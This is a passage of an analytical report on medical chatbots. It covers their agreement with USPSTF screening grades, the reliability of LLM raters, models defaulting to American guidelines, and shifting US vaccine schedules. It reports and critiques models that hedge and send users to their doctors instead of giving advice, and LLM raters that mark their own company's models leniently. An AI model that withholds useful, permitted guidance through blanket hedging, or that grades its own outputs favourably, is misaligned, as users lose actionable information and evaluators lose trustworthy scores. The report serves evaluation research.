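| Median model | 56.78% | 66.14% |
| Lowest model | 45.19% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 50.36% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| All answers together | 55.11% | 67.71% |

The improvement appears to come from newer models. The three models tested in both waves scored within about two percentage points of their earlier results, so the marking probably didn't become easier. But the rise in the bottom row exaggerates the progress, because the second wave included only each company's strongest available models.

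Concordance on cancer topics rose from 73.50% in the first wave to 83.15% in the second. The published tables don't give a separate figure for mammography, although the answers are in the study's public data. Concordance was much lower for recommendations about children, at 22.08% in the first wave and 36.47% in the second.

The most revealing breakdown is by the USPSTF's own grades.

| Grade | Recommendations | Concordance, 2025 | Concordance, 2026 |
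|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 84.76% | 93.28% |
| B | 40 | 72.93% | 83.85% |
| C | 8 | 91.82% | 94.94% |
| D | 22 | 61.71% | 82.71% |
| I | 58 | 28.33% | 40.68% |

### Why C grades score highest

A C grade leaves the decision to the doctor and the patient, which is close to saying "It depends on your circumstances, so discuss it with your doctor." The models gave some version of this reply to almost every question, so their high score on C grades is weak evidence that they know which services have one.

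Under strict rating, a model that gave this reply to all 142 questions would match only the eight C grades, or 5.6% of the list. For a 42-year-old woman asking about mammograms, the reply would have matched until the USPSTF raised its grade in 2024.

In practice, the rater was sometimes lenient. Johnson and Gaissmaier reproduce an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a pregnant user who asked about counselling to support breastfeeding, a service with a B grade. The answer listed the benefits, called the decision personal and encouraged her to talk to her healthcare provider. The rater marked it as a match, apparently because it leaned in favour of the service. When the same rater could choose from four categories, it classed the answer as equivocating.

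### Why I grades score lowest

I grades make up 41% of the recommendations. Judging by the rates for each grade, they account for about three-quarters of the mismatches in the second wave (about 330 of 444). Without the I-grade questions, concordance for the ten models together would have been about 86% instead of 68%.

To match an I grade, an answer has to convey that there is too little evidence. An answer can fail by recommending the service, by advising against it, or by sending the user to a doctor without mentioning the gap in the evidence. The published tables don't show how often each happened.

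Some of the answers marked wrong may have followed another guideline body. A chatbot that tells a healthy woman of 76 to continue mammograms is giving the ACR's advice, but its answer doesn't match the USPSTF's I grade. The same problem arises with MRI for dense breasts, which the ACP advises against.

This could have a large effect on a model's score. A model that matched the USPSTF on all 84 other recommendations but gave another body's firm advice on every I grade would score only 59%. Other bodies won't have firm advice on all 58 I-grade topics, but if they had it on a third of them, a model that always followed it would lose about 14 percentage points. A model that answered "There is too little evidence to say" would get full marks on those topics, although the user would not learn that other bodies do give advice.

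### What the equivocation category hides

The rater classed 98% of answers as equivocating in the first wave and 84.71% in the second. Johnson and Gaissmaier conclude that models depart from USPSTF recommendations mainly because they avoid definite statements, but their figures give reason to doubt this.

In the first wave, the rater classed 3,824 of the 3,976 answers as equivocating both times. Even if the other 152 were all among the 2,070 answers that matched the USPSTF, at least 93% of the matching answers were classed as equivocating. By the same arithmetic, at least 91% of the mismatches were too. Because the label applies to nearly all the answers in both groups, it can't explain why some matched and others didn't.

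The "equivocation" label is so common partly because the category is broad. Johnson and Gaissmaier write that equivocation can mean presenting several conflicting views without choosing one, or presenting one view and leaving the user to find the others. They group the two together because neither gives the user a definitive recommendation.

When guidelines disagree, the most important distinction is between answers that fully disclose the disagreement and answers that give no advice. Suppose one answer tells the 42-year-old woman what the USPSTF, ACR, ACS and ACP each recommend and leaves the choice to her, while another tells her only to ask her doctor. Both would probably be scored as equivocation, so a model could switch from the second kind of answer to the first on every disputed question without changing its equivocation rate.

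The category also depends on how the rater reads a referral. Claude Opus 4.8's answer about syphilis screening in pregnancy began with a statement that screening is widely recommended. It cited the USPSTF's A grade, mentioned similar recommendations from many other health organisations, and ended by referring the user to their obstetric provider for details such as how to interpret the results. The rater classed it as a recommendation. The breastfeeding answer also ended with a referral, but it presented the decision itself as personal.

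The syphilis answer is a good example of how to answer a settled question, because it states that the guideline bodies agree. The study's scoring gives no extra credit for doing so.

### How the prompt changes the score

In the second wave, Johnson and Gaissmaier also varied the prompt in five ways. They removed the disclaimer, leaving only the user's question. In an "iterative" version, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to clarify or be more definitive. The other three were few-shot prompts, which include examples; role-based prompts, which give the model a persona; and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask it to reason step by step. For these three, they had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each rewrite the baseline prompts.

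| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Average of the ten models | Answers classed as equivocating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.77% | 81.29% | 67.6% | 84.71% |
| No disclaimer | 80.58% | 87.77% | 69.8% | 50.80% |
| Iterative | 90.71% | 80.14% | 70.1% | 64.72% |
| Few-shot | 78.74% | 86.16% | 69.5% | 98.13% |
| Role-based | 89.18% | 86.63% | 75.8% | 68.79% |
| Chain-of-thought | 92.89% | 95.96% | 81.4% | 72.27% |

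The highest concordance was 87.77% (122 of 139 answers) both with and without the disclaimer, but different models happened to reach it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with the disclaimer and fell to 80.58% without it, while GPT-5.5 rose to 87.77%. The study's abstract reports that removing the disclaimer did not alter the highest-performing model's concordance, without noting that the model had changed. Of the other eight models, four improved by about 4 to 11 percentage points, one fell by 7 and three barely changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once per prompt and a single answer is worth 0.7 points.

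Removing the disclaimer had a much clearer effect on equivocation, which fell from 84.71% to 50.80%. Much of the caution in the baseline test may have been a response to the user repeatedly insisting that the advice was hypothetical. The question without the disclaimer is also closer to what a woman would type, so 51% is probably the better estimate of how often she would get an equivocal answer. The first wave had no test without the disclaimer, so its 98% rate may be inflated for the same reason.

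The table gives a second reason to doubt that equivocation explains the mismatches. Average concordance was almost the same for few-shot prompts (69.5%) and prompts without the disclaimer (69.8%), but answers to the few-shot prompts were equivocal nearly twice as often. Chain-of-thought prompts had the highest concordance for every model, although their answers were equivocal more often than answers to the bare question.

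Reasoning step by step may help a model recall the evidence and reach the USPSTF's conclusion. But other language models wrote the prompts and may have added hints, such as a reminder to consider official guidelines. The comparison can't separate the effect of such hints from the effect of step-by-step reasoning. The result is more useful to a company writing instructions for a health chatbot than to the public, who rarely write such prompts. It also doesn't show that models tell users when guideline bodies disagree. A prompt that brings answers closer to the USPSTF's advice could make a model less likely to mention the ACR's or the ACP's.

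Asking for a grade instead of advice also raised the scores. When Johnson and Gaissmaier told the models to assign each service a USPSTF grade, the best model was right 85.92% of the time in the first wave and 94.37% in the second. GPT-4.1 was the best in the first wave, but its ordinary advice matched the USPSTF only 59.42% of the time. Its advice evidently left out much of the information it had about the USPSTF's position.

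Johnson and Gaissmaier take this as further evidence that equivocation causes the mismatches, because a model can't hedge when it has to pick a letter. Another possible explanation is that the grading scale includes "too little evidence" as an available answer, which could help on the 58 I grades, where ordinary advice did worst. I was still the hardest grade for the models to assign. Some models could barely use the scale. Llama 3.3 8B matched only 31.69% of the grades, while answering "I" every time would have matched 41%.

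### Whether a language model can do the marking

All of these figures depend on GPT-4.1 mini's marks. Johnson and Gaissmaier did no rating themselves. They checked the rater by comparing its two runs, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the runs agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. The runs agreed on 94.5% of answers in the first wave. Since about 55% of answers matched, two raters marking at random at that rate would agree about 50.5% of the time. Kappa was therefore (0.945 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.89. It was 0.94 in the second wave.

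These values are high, but they measure only repeatability. Both runs used the same model with the same instructions, so they would repeat any systematic error. If GPT-4.1 mini scored every "Talk to your doctor" as a match for a B grade, it would do so both times, and kappa would be perfect. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated runs of one prompt measure only the randomness in a model's output. Measuring how often a rater is right requires a set of answers whose correct marks are already known.

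Models can be consistent and still wrong. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, a test on intensive care questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer at least eight times out of ten on 93% of questions. Nearly a quarter of those consistent answers were wrong.

#### Lenient raters

A rater's errors may also run mostly in one direction. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed science answers against ten-point checklists, with the correct marks known in advance. It credited 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked but missed only 0.1% of those it contained. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects, then

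$$\text{observed score} = t\,(1-r) + (1-t)\,a$$

Suppose GPT-4.1 mini had the same error rates when comparing advice with the USPSTF's as in Zhu's task. The first wave's overall score of 55% would then correspond to a true score of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.8's 88% to 86%. A lenient rater raises weak models' scores more than strong models', so the models look more alike than they are. These numbers are only an illustration, because Zhu's task was different and the USPSTF study didn't measure its rater's errors.

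Some evidence suggests that LLM raters are lenient about uncertainty in particular. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from health conversations and checked whether models noticed the gap. In a sample of 50 answers, four LLM raters judged 66% to 84% of the responses appropriate, while two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% appropriate. All four LLM raters were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the sample is small and the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of it.

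Adding more raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The stricter clinician agreed with the verdict on only 74% of the 31 answers that all four of Afrasyab's raters approved. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three LLM raters agreed with each other more than three human annotators did when judging how comprehensive an answer was, but each LLM rater's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average. That average was a poor standard because the humans barely agreed among themselves, but the LLM raters' agreement with each other was not evidence that they were right.

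#### Raters from the same company

Raters may also favour related models. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers overconfident, while raters from three other companies put the figure at 30%. GPT-5.5 marked every model leniently, which explained part of the gap, but some of it remained after Afrasyab adjusted for that. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* that four of five models marked their own answers more favourably than unrelated raters did.

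GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.5 are both OpenAI models, so GPT-5.5's scores against the USPSTF could be slightly too high. Such a bias might have contributed to GPT-5.5's lead without the disclaimer, but it couldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 led in the baseline test.

#### How well raters match experts

The best of the nine LLM raters tested by Philipp and colleagues agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as the physicians themselves did, with a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709. But the raters were judging short factual answers and had a reference answer to compare them with. Seven of the nine also almost never declined to give a verdict, whereas the physicians declined more often as the questions became harder.

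*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, LLM raters agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). Raters generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. In one study, an LLM rater agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so the choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of rater.

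An LLM rater's performance on one task is also a poor guide to its performance on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), none of eight LLM raters matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five clinical tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking an LLM rater against physicians separately for each criterion. A rater that reliably recognises a recommendation to have a mammogram may still be poor at recognising an answer that explains why guideline bodies disagree.

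Johnson and Gaissmaier defend their choice by saying that they had thousands of answers to mark and no money for experts, and that experts also make mistakes. Their point about mistakes has good support. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Of the seven groups of criteria, those about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate, at 19.2%.

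They found that physicians were much more likely to disagree when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Wording questions carefully may therefore make marking more consistent than avoiding controversial topics would.

Cost is a good reason not to have experts mark every answer, but they could have marked a few hundred, including some from each grade, to estimate how often GPT-4.1 mini accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Without those error rates, large differences between models or grades are more trustworthy than small ones.

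### Whether caution is a fault

Johnson and Gaissmaier's first version of the paper, submitted in November 2025, covered only the first wave. They concluded from the models' departures from official guidance that it was still important to direct the public to authoritative sources. In the version published in July 2026, they describe the newer models as promising sources of guidance and suggest that equivocation may be an understandable bias toward safety. This change came partly from the newer models' better scores and partly from a reviewer, who pointed out that sending people to look for more information can have benefits. Both versions report the same 98% equivocation rate for the first wave.

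The published paper gives arguments for and against caution. The argument against it is that bodies such as the USPSTF exist to give a clear signal on subjects that most people would struggle to sort out for themselves, and a model that surrounds the recommendation with other perspectives may make that signal confusing. The argument for it is that caution may encourage patients to deliberate, give them more control and lead them to decide together with their doctors, and that it keeps a chatbot from taking the place of a clinician.

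The first argument is strong for settled questions. A pregnant woman who asks about syphilis screening gains nothing from an answer that makes it sound optional. The argument is much weaker for a 42-year-old woman who asks about mammograms, because a definite answer stays clear only as long as she hears from one guideline body. Johnson and Gaissmaier leave open whether the right standard is the USPSTF, another authority or human clinicians, and they cite earlier research that found little agreement between countries on preventive care.

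The argument from patient choice doesn't justify every cautious answer either. A woman who hears only that the decision is personal has nothing to base it on. She could choose better if she knew what each body recommends and how many false alarms come with yearly screening. It is unknown whether people who receive a cautious answer go on to look for more information, and Johnson and Gaissmaier list this as a question for future research.

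## Testing whose guideline a model follows

Testers who score a model against only one guideline can't tell whether an answer that departs from it is a mistake or another body's advice. They can distinguish these by writing cases in which two guidelines call for different actions. The action the model recommends then shows which body's advice its answer matches, even if the answer doesn't name a guideline.

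### Building the cases

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study, automated this work. It started from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has a US edition and an international edition. The international edition also draws on British, European and other guidelines. A language model compared the editions on 82 topics and listed the differences, ignoring differences only in drug names or units. A further check kept a difference only if it would change what a doctor did and neither edition gave the other's advice elsewhere. The model then wrote cases about patients for whom the difference would decide the treatment. This produced 731 pairs of cases, each pair made up of a US version and an international version.

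One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. US guidelines recommend a statin for people aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. Britain's NICE recommends routinely offering one only when the risk is at least 10%. Whether an answer recommends a statin for her therefore shows which country's advice it matches.

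Some answers will fit both guidelines, such as "CT or MRI", and some will fit neither. It helps to count these separately. If *n*<sub>A</sub> answers match only body A and *n*<sub>B</sub> match only body B, then

$$\text{preference for A} = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

Concordance includes wrong answers in the total, while preference excludes them. If a model gives guideline body A's advice 60 times, body B's 20 times and a wrong answer 20 times, its concordance with A is 60% (60 of 100) and its preference for A is 75% (60 of 80).

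The cases should also be balanced so that the American guideline recommends doing less in about half of them. If it always recommends the extra scan or drug, a model that leans toward doing more will appear to follow American guidelines whichever source it uses. This is a risk because language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, according to research cited in the Google study.

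### Thirty neuroradiology cases

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to brain and spine imaging. Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital in France looked for situations in which an American society and one elsewhere gave conflicting advice on whether, when or how to scan, or which scan to use. They then wrote 30 fictional patient cases, in each of which American advice conflicted with one guideline from elsewhere. The guidelines came from 18 societies in the US, France, the UK, Canada and Europe as a whole.

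In March and April 2025, the researchers gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China, without naming a guideline. The two neuroradiologists separately judged which guideline each answer matched. They agreed on 93% of their ratings across the whole study and settled the rest by discussion. An answer that suggested a wrong or non-existent scan counted as following neither guideline.

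Each model gave the American advice in 27 of the 30 English cases (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.4% to 96.5%). Each model therefore gave other countries' advice in at most three cases, and the main results group those countries together. A model that chose at random between American and other advice would give 27 or more American answers about four times in a million. A second run a day later gave consistent results. But all three models were tested on the same cases, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the result would hold for other cases.

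Translating the cases into French barely changed the pattern. The number of cases in which the model followed the American guideline fell to 26 for o3, 25 for DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral. A question in French probably isn't about an American patient, though the patient may not be in France either.

The study measures which advice the models gave by default, but it does not report how many answers mentioned that the guidelines conflict.

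The researchers also told the models which guideline to use for each case, once naming the American guideline and once the other. They repeated this with web search on, and again with the guideline's full text attached.

| Correct answers out of 30 (US guideline / other guideline) | Name only | Name and web search | Name and full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23 / 11 | 27 / 24 | 30 / 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 / 9 | 25 / 19 | 28 / 24 |
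| DeepSeek R1 | 26 / 9 | 24 / 15 | 28 / 26 |

The models got the non-American guidelines right about a third of the time when given only a name, and most of the time when given the full text. Much of the apparent preference may therefore come from not knowing the other guideline well enough to apply it. Some errors remained even with the full text. According to the abstract, it restored accuracy above 90% in all models, but DeepSeek reached exactly 90% and Mistral 86.7%.

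The gains seen with search and attachments may also come partly from a change of product, because the researchers ran those tests on the companies' public websites and the others through direct connections to the models.

They later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google. It gave American advice in 19 of the English cases, the other guideline's advice in none, and neither in 11. Every English answer that followed a guideline followed the American one, so the model's 63% concordance with American guidelines, compared with the larger models' 90%, doesn't show a weaker preference for them. In French, it gave American advice 18 times and the other advice twice, so 90% of the answers that followed a guideline followed the American one.

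### When the prompt states the country

Bazerbachi's team didn't test whether stating a location would change the advice. The Google study named the country in every prompt, and seven Gemini models still followed the right edition less often in international cases (about 58% on average) than in American ones (about 69%). Web search raised the international figure by 4.2 percentage points and left the American one almost unchanged. Supplying the right edition raised the international figure to 77.0% and roughly halved the gap.

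Some answers mentioned NHS pathways or the British emergency number, 999, but applied criteria more typical of the US. The researchers don't report how many of the international failures matched American advice, so the 11-point gap mixes a preference for American guidelines with ordinary error. A Gemini model graded the answers, and physicians checked its grading, but not for the regional cases.

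A smaller experiment shows how much a stated location can matter. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model could recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

| Language | Sent to emergency room, no location | Sent to emergency room, patient in the US |
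|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language. The emergency rate for the English prompt fell from 30% to 7% when the prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. When the Japanese prompt was translated into English, the rate was 37%, so the model had evidently interpreted the symptoms correctly. Location never appeared in its stated reasons.

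Wong concludes that the model guesses the country from the language and applies that country's habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt placed the patient in the US. The experiment also used only one model and one case, chosen because its urgency was unclear, and it didn't compare guidelines. It is good evidence that location and language can change advice without the answer showing it, but not that the model followed a particular guideline body.

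### Possible causes

Bazerbachi and colleagues think the main cause is almost certainly an imbalance in the training text. They note that 93% of the text behind an earlier GPT model was in English, and that American sources dominate medical writing in English. American research is also cited most in other countries' guidelines. It received 30.6% of the citations in 77 lung cancer guidelines, and no other country's research reached 15%. They also suggest that the people who rate answers during training often judge them by American rules, and that European privacy law limits the release of European medical data. They draw these arguments from other research, and their study tested none of them.

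| Possible cause | What these studies tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More American text in training | Nothing directly, since no study varied the training text | Unknown |
| Language of the question | Imaging cases in two languages; one symptom case in six | Little change in French; large changes in emergency advice |
| Assumed location | Stating the country | Emergency advice changed; Gemini models still did worse outside the US |
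| Search results | Search with the guideline or country already given | Usually better on non-American advice |
| Nationality of raters in training | Nothing | Unknown |
| Developer's country | Models from the US, France and China | The same American preference |

The results on language don't necessarily conflict. Wong's patient was close to the threshold between two actions, where a small influence can change the answer. The imaging study used 30 different cases, many of which may have been further from a threshold.

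Both studies told the model which guideline or country to search for. Neither tested search with a question that gave no hint of either, which would be closest to ordinary use. They therefore don't show whether search results cause a default to American guidelines or correct one.

The imaging study provides limited evidence on whether a developer's country affects which guidelines its model follows. It included no Chinese guidelines, so it did not test DeepSeek on advice from its home country, and it tested Mistral on such advice only in the cases based on French guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* suggests that a developer's country can matter, because GPT-5 was better than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 at naming guidelines from most regions, but not at naming those from mainland China.

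The same benchmark indirectly supports the training explanation. Most of the models it tested were better at naming guidelines from the US, the UK and the World Health Organization than those from elsewhere. Four of the eight couldn't name any from a small European society for digestive disorders. But because British guidelines are also among the familiar ones, "more American text" may be too narrow a description.

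### Other countries' guidelines and screening

Most studies that compare models' answers with non-American guidelines can't identify which guideline a model follows by default. In *Comparing German medical guidelines with recommendations by large language models*, Gieser, Pudasaini and Müller (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity 34 questions about hemolytic uremic syndrome, a rare disease that damages children's kidneys. ChatGPT-4o agreed fully or almost fully with the German guideline on 24 questions and Perplexity on 23. The remaining answers could have been wrong or followed another country's guideline.

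Comparing a model's answers with several guidelines can show which one it follows only if the guidelines disagree on the cases tested. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared GPT-5.4's answers with German, European and American guidelines and found broadly similar concordance with all three. The researchers drew the 30 patients at random from hospital records rather than selecting cases on which the guidelines differ, so one answer could often satisfy all three. They also loaded the guidelines into the chatbot, so the study can't show which one it would follow by default.

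No published study appears to have tested in this way whether models follow American screening advice or British, European or Australian advice. The colorectal study by Huo's team contains one suitable case, the 49-year-old on whom the USPSTF and the Canadian Cancer Society disagree. When the researchers posed as a doctor, ChatGPT and Google Bard gave the USPSTF's advice, although the team worked in Ontario. But this is a single case from 2023, and a general tendency to recommend more screening would produce the same answer.

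The neuroradiology results are about scans that doctors order for particular patients, not routine tests for healthy people. The method and the warning that a question in another language may still get American advice both apply to screening, but the 90% figure doesn't. The models are from early 2025, and Bazerbachi and colleagues point out that neuroradiology has unusually many guidelines, some of them contradictory, so other fields might show a smaller effect. National screening programmes also publish a lot of material for the public, so a model may have been trained on more of their advice than on a specialist society's scanning protocol.

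### What a preference proves

A consistent preference shows that a model's advice favors one body over another, but not that the model drew on that body's guideline. In the imaging study, o3 matched American guidelines in 27 cases when the prompt named no guidelines, but in only 23 when the prompt told it to follow the American ones. Some of its American answers may have come from textbooks, research papers or common practice that agreed with the guideline. Each case compared the American advice with only one alternative, so in some cases the American advice may also be the most common worldwide.

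A model's preference for one country's guideline doesn't make its advice bad. American stroke protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give clot-dissolving drugs, while French ones favour an early MRI for what it reveals about the cause and likely outcome. Either can work, but a hospital organised around one can't simply switch because a chatbot recommends the other. Advice does harm when it doesn't fit where the patient is, and the patient can't see this if the answer doesn't mention a country. *WildSEEK* (2026) tests how models answer people looking for information. When a question gives no sign of the country, the test penalises an answer that includes American rules unless it clearly labels them as American or prompts the user to check local ones.

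A preference for American guidelines also doesn't show which American body's advice a model gives on mammograms. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the ACS's, but current models may differ. The same method would work here if the tester asked about several ages. For a woman of 42, a firm recommendation of a mammogram every year points to the ACR, and one of a mammogram every two years points to the USPSTF. For a healthy woman of 76, advice to continue screening fits the ACR and the ACS but not the USPSTF. A model that recommended mammograms every two years at 42 and continued screening at 76 would match the USPSTF on the first answer and the ACR and the ACS on the second, so its advice as a whole would follow none of the three.

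## Questions about childhood vaccines, where US federal and pediatric schedules differ

The US government's position on childhood vaccines changed three times between December 2025 and March 2026, and the schedule that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now publishes conflicts with the president's stated policy. This complicates testing whose advice a model follows, because such a test assumes that each body has one position at a time. A chatbot may give last winter's federal advice, the current federal advice or the pediatricians' advice, and a tester needs to know the dates to tell them apart.

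### How the schedules split

Drug Topics (2026) reports that the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) pledged in 1993 to keep a single vaccine schedule. The CDC updated its schedule each year on the advice of an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the whole panel and then appointed new members. That December, the new members voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth, according to the American Liver Foundation's *CDC ends universal hepatitis B birth dose* (2026). The CDC accepted the change on December 16.

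On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without ACIP. It removed no vaccine but stopped recommending several for every child, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) explains. The AAP published its own schedule on January 26 and declined to endorse the CDC's for the first time since the pledge. The AAP largely kept its advice from August 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*.

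| Vaccine | Earlier CDC advice, which the AAP largely kept | CDC schedule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B at birth | All newborns | Newborns whose mothers are infected or untested; shared decision for the rest |
| Hepatitis A, meningococcal ACWY | All children | High-risk children; shared decision for the rest |
| Rotavirus, influenza | All children | Shared decision |
| COVID-19 | Routine from 6 months | Shared decision |
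| HPV | Two or three doses | One dose |

"Shared decision" means that the parents and the child's doctor decide together whether the child gets the vaccine. It isn't advice against the vaccine. The ACP takes the same approach to mammograms at 42, except that there the patient makes the decision with her doctor.

The January schedule also moved RSV protection for infants from "all children" to "high-risk groups", but still recommended it for the same babies. A tester who compared only the labels would count this as a conflict.

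American medical organisations have sided with the AAP. *Child Adolescent Immunization Schedule*, a practice alert for family physicians, reports that no medical organisation endorsed the January schedule. ContagionLive (2026) reports that the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases endorses the AAP's schedule. Some states have adopted medical societies' schedules in their own vaccine policies. Washington State's health department kept recommending the hepatitis B birth dose, according to the Snohomish County Health Department's *Hepatitis B Vaccine Birth Dose Health Care Provider FAQ*. A parent's state can therefore be a third source of advice, and a tester should record whether the prompt names a state.

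### What the courts changed

The AAP and others sued, and on March 16, 2026, a federal district court in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and the votes they had taken. The CDC then restored its July 2025 schedules. MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order* lists the routine hepatitis B birth dose and the earlier advice on hepatitis A, influenza, meningococcal ACWY, rotavirus and HPV as restored. COVID-19 isn't on that list, so it may be the only vaccine in the table on which the CDC's posted schedule still differs from the AAP's.

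The Arizona Public Health Association points out that the judge ruled on how Kennedy had made the changes, not on their scientific merit. So a chatbot would be wrong to tell a parent that "a court found the new schedule unsafe."

The government appealed in April. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on October 6, Zorn argued that the order was keeping ACIP from meeting at all, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeal judge couldn't tell what authority the order rested on. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

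On August 10, President Trump signed an executive order that recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children and puts others, including hepatitis A and B, in the high-risk or shared-decision categories, according to the American Hospital Association. Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* explains that the executive order states the administration's policy but doesn't change the CDC's schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can still issue new vaccine recommendations without violating the court's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, so the federal advice could change again before the appeal ends.

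### The reasons on each side

The administration mainly argues by comparing the US with other rich countries. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the US recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer nation, and more than twice as many doses as some European ones. In the assessment behind the January schedule, HHS identified ten diseases against which all 20 comparison countries recommend vaccination. It kept the US recommendations for those diseases but reduced the number of HPV doses. It also argued that giving parents more say could rebuild trust in vaccines, and that manufacturers have too little incentive to study side effects.

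The Congressional Research Service found that the assessment didn't make clear how it chose the peer countries, and that it included little about how common the diseases are in the US and almost nothing about access to health care there. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar amounts of rotavirus disease before vaccination, but their recommendations on the vaccine differed. The number of countries that recommend a vaccine therefore reflects their priorities as well as the evidence.

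The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said after the August order that no new evidence justified significant changes. The practice alert also criticizes the "shared decision" label. Before 2025, ACIP used it for vaccines that would help some individuals but probably do little for the population as a whole, and several vaccines that the January schedule moved into the category clearly don't fit that description.

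California Insider's *Why CDC Stopped Recommending Hepatitis B Vaccination for Most Newborns* reports that Cynthia Nevison, a CDC contractor, told ACIP that the risk of a mother infecting her baby with hepatitis B at birth was confined to about 0.5% of pregnancies. Babies of mothers known to be infected would still get the shot. The American Academy of Pediatrics defends the universal dose as a safety net against infection at birth. It cites the low number of reported mother-to-baby infections, 17 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, as progress that ending the dose would put at risk. The country reached those numbers with the universal recommendation in place, though someone who thinks the dose unnecessary could also cite them.

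A Mass General Brigham team simulated 3.6 million American babies up to age 20 and compared three hepatitis B vaccination policies for those whose mothers had tested negative. Waiting until two months led to 19% more chronic infections than vaccinating every baby at birth, and shared decision-making led to 83% more, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. Under shared decision-making, 1.8 million children, half the group, were still unprotected at 20, against 232,000 with the universal birth dose. Most of the projected harm therefore seems to come from children who never complete the vaccine series rather than from the delay, so the 83% figure depends heavily on how many families the team assumed would go without the vaccine.

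### The America.gov assistant

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering "only from official government sources". The next day, Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). She had asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it answered some correctly and others incorrectly. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

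Much of a chatbot's answer depends on which sources it is allowed to use. When the CDC and the AAP shared a schedule, a chatbot limited to federal pages also gave parents the AAP's advice. After the schedules split, the same limit excluded that advice. For mammograms, it would allow guidance from the USPSTF, a government-convened panel, but exclude the ACR, ACS and ACP, so a 42-year-old woman would probably be told only to have a mammogram every two years.

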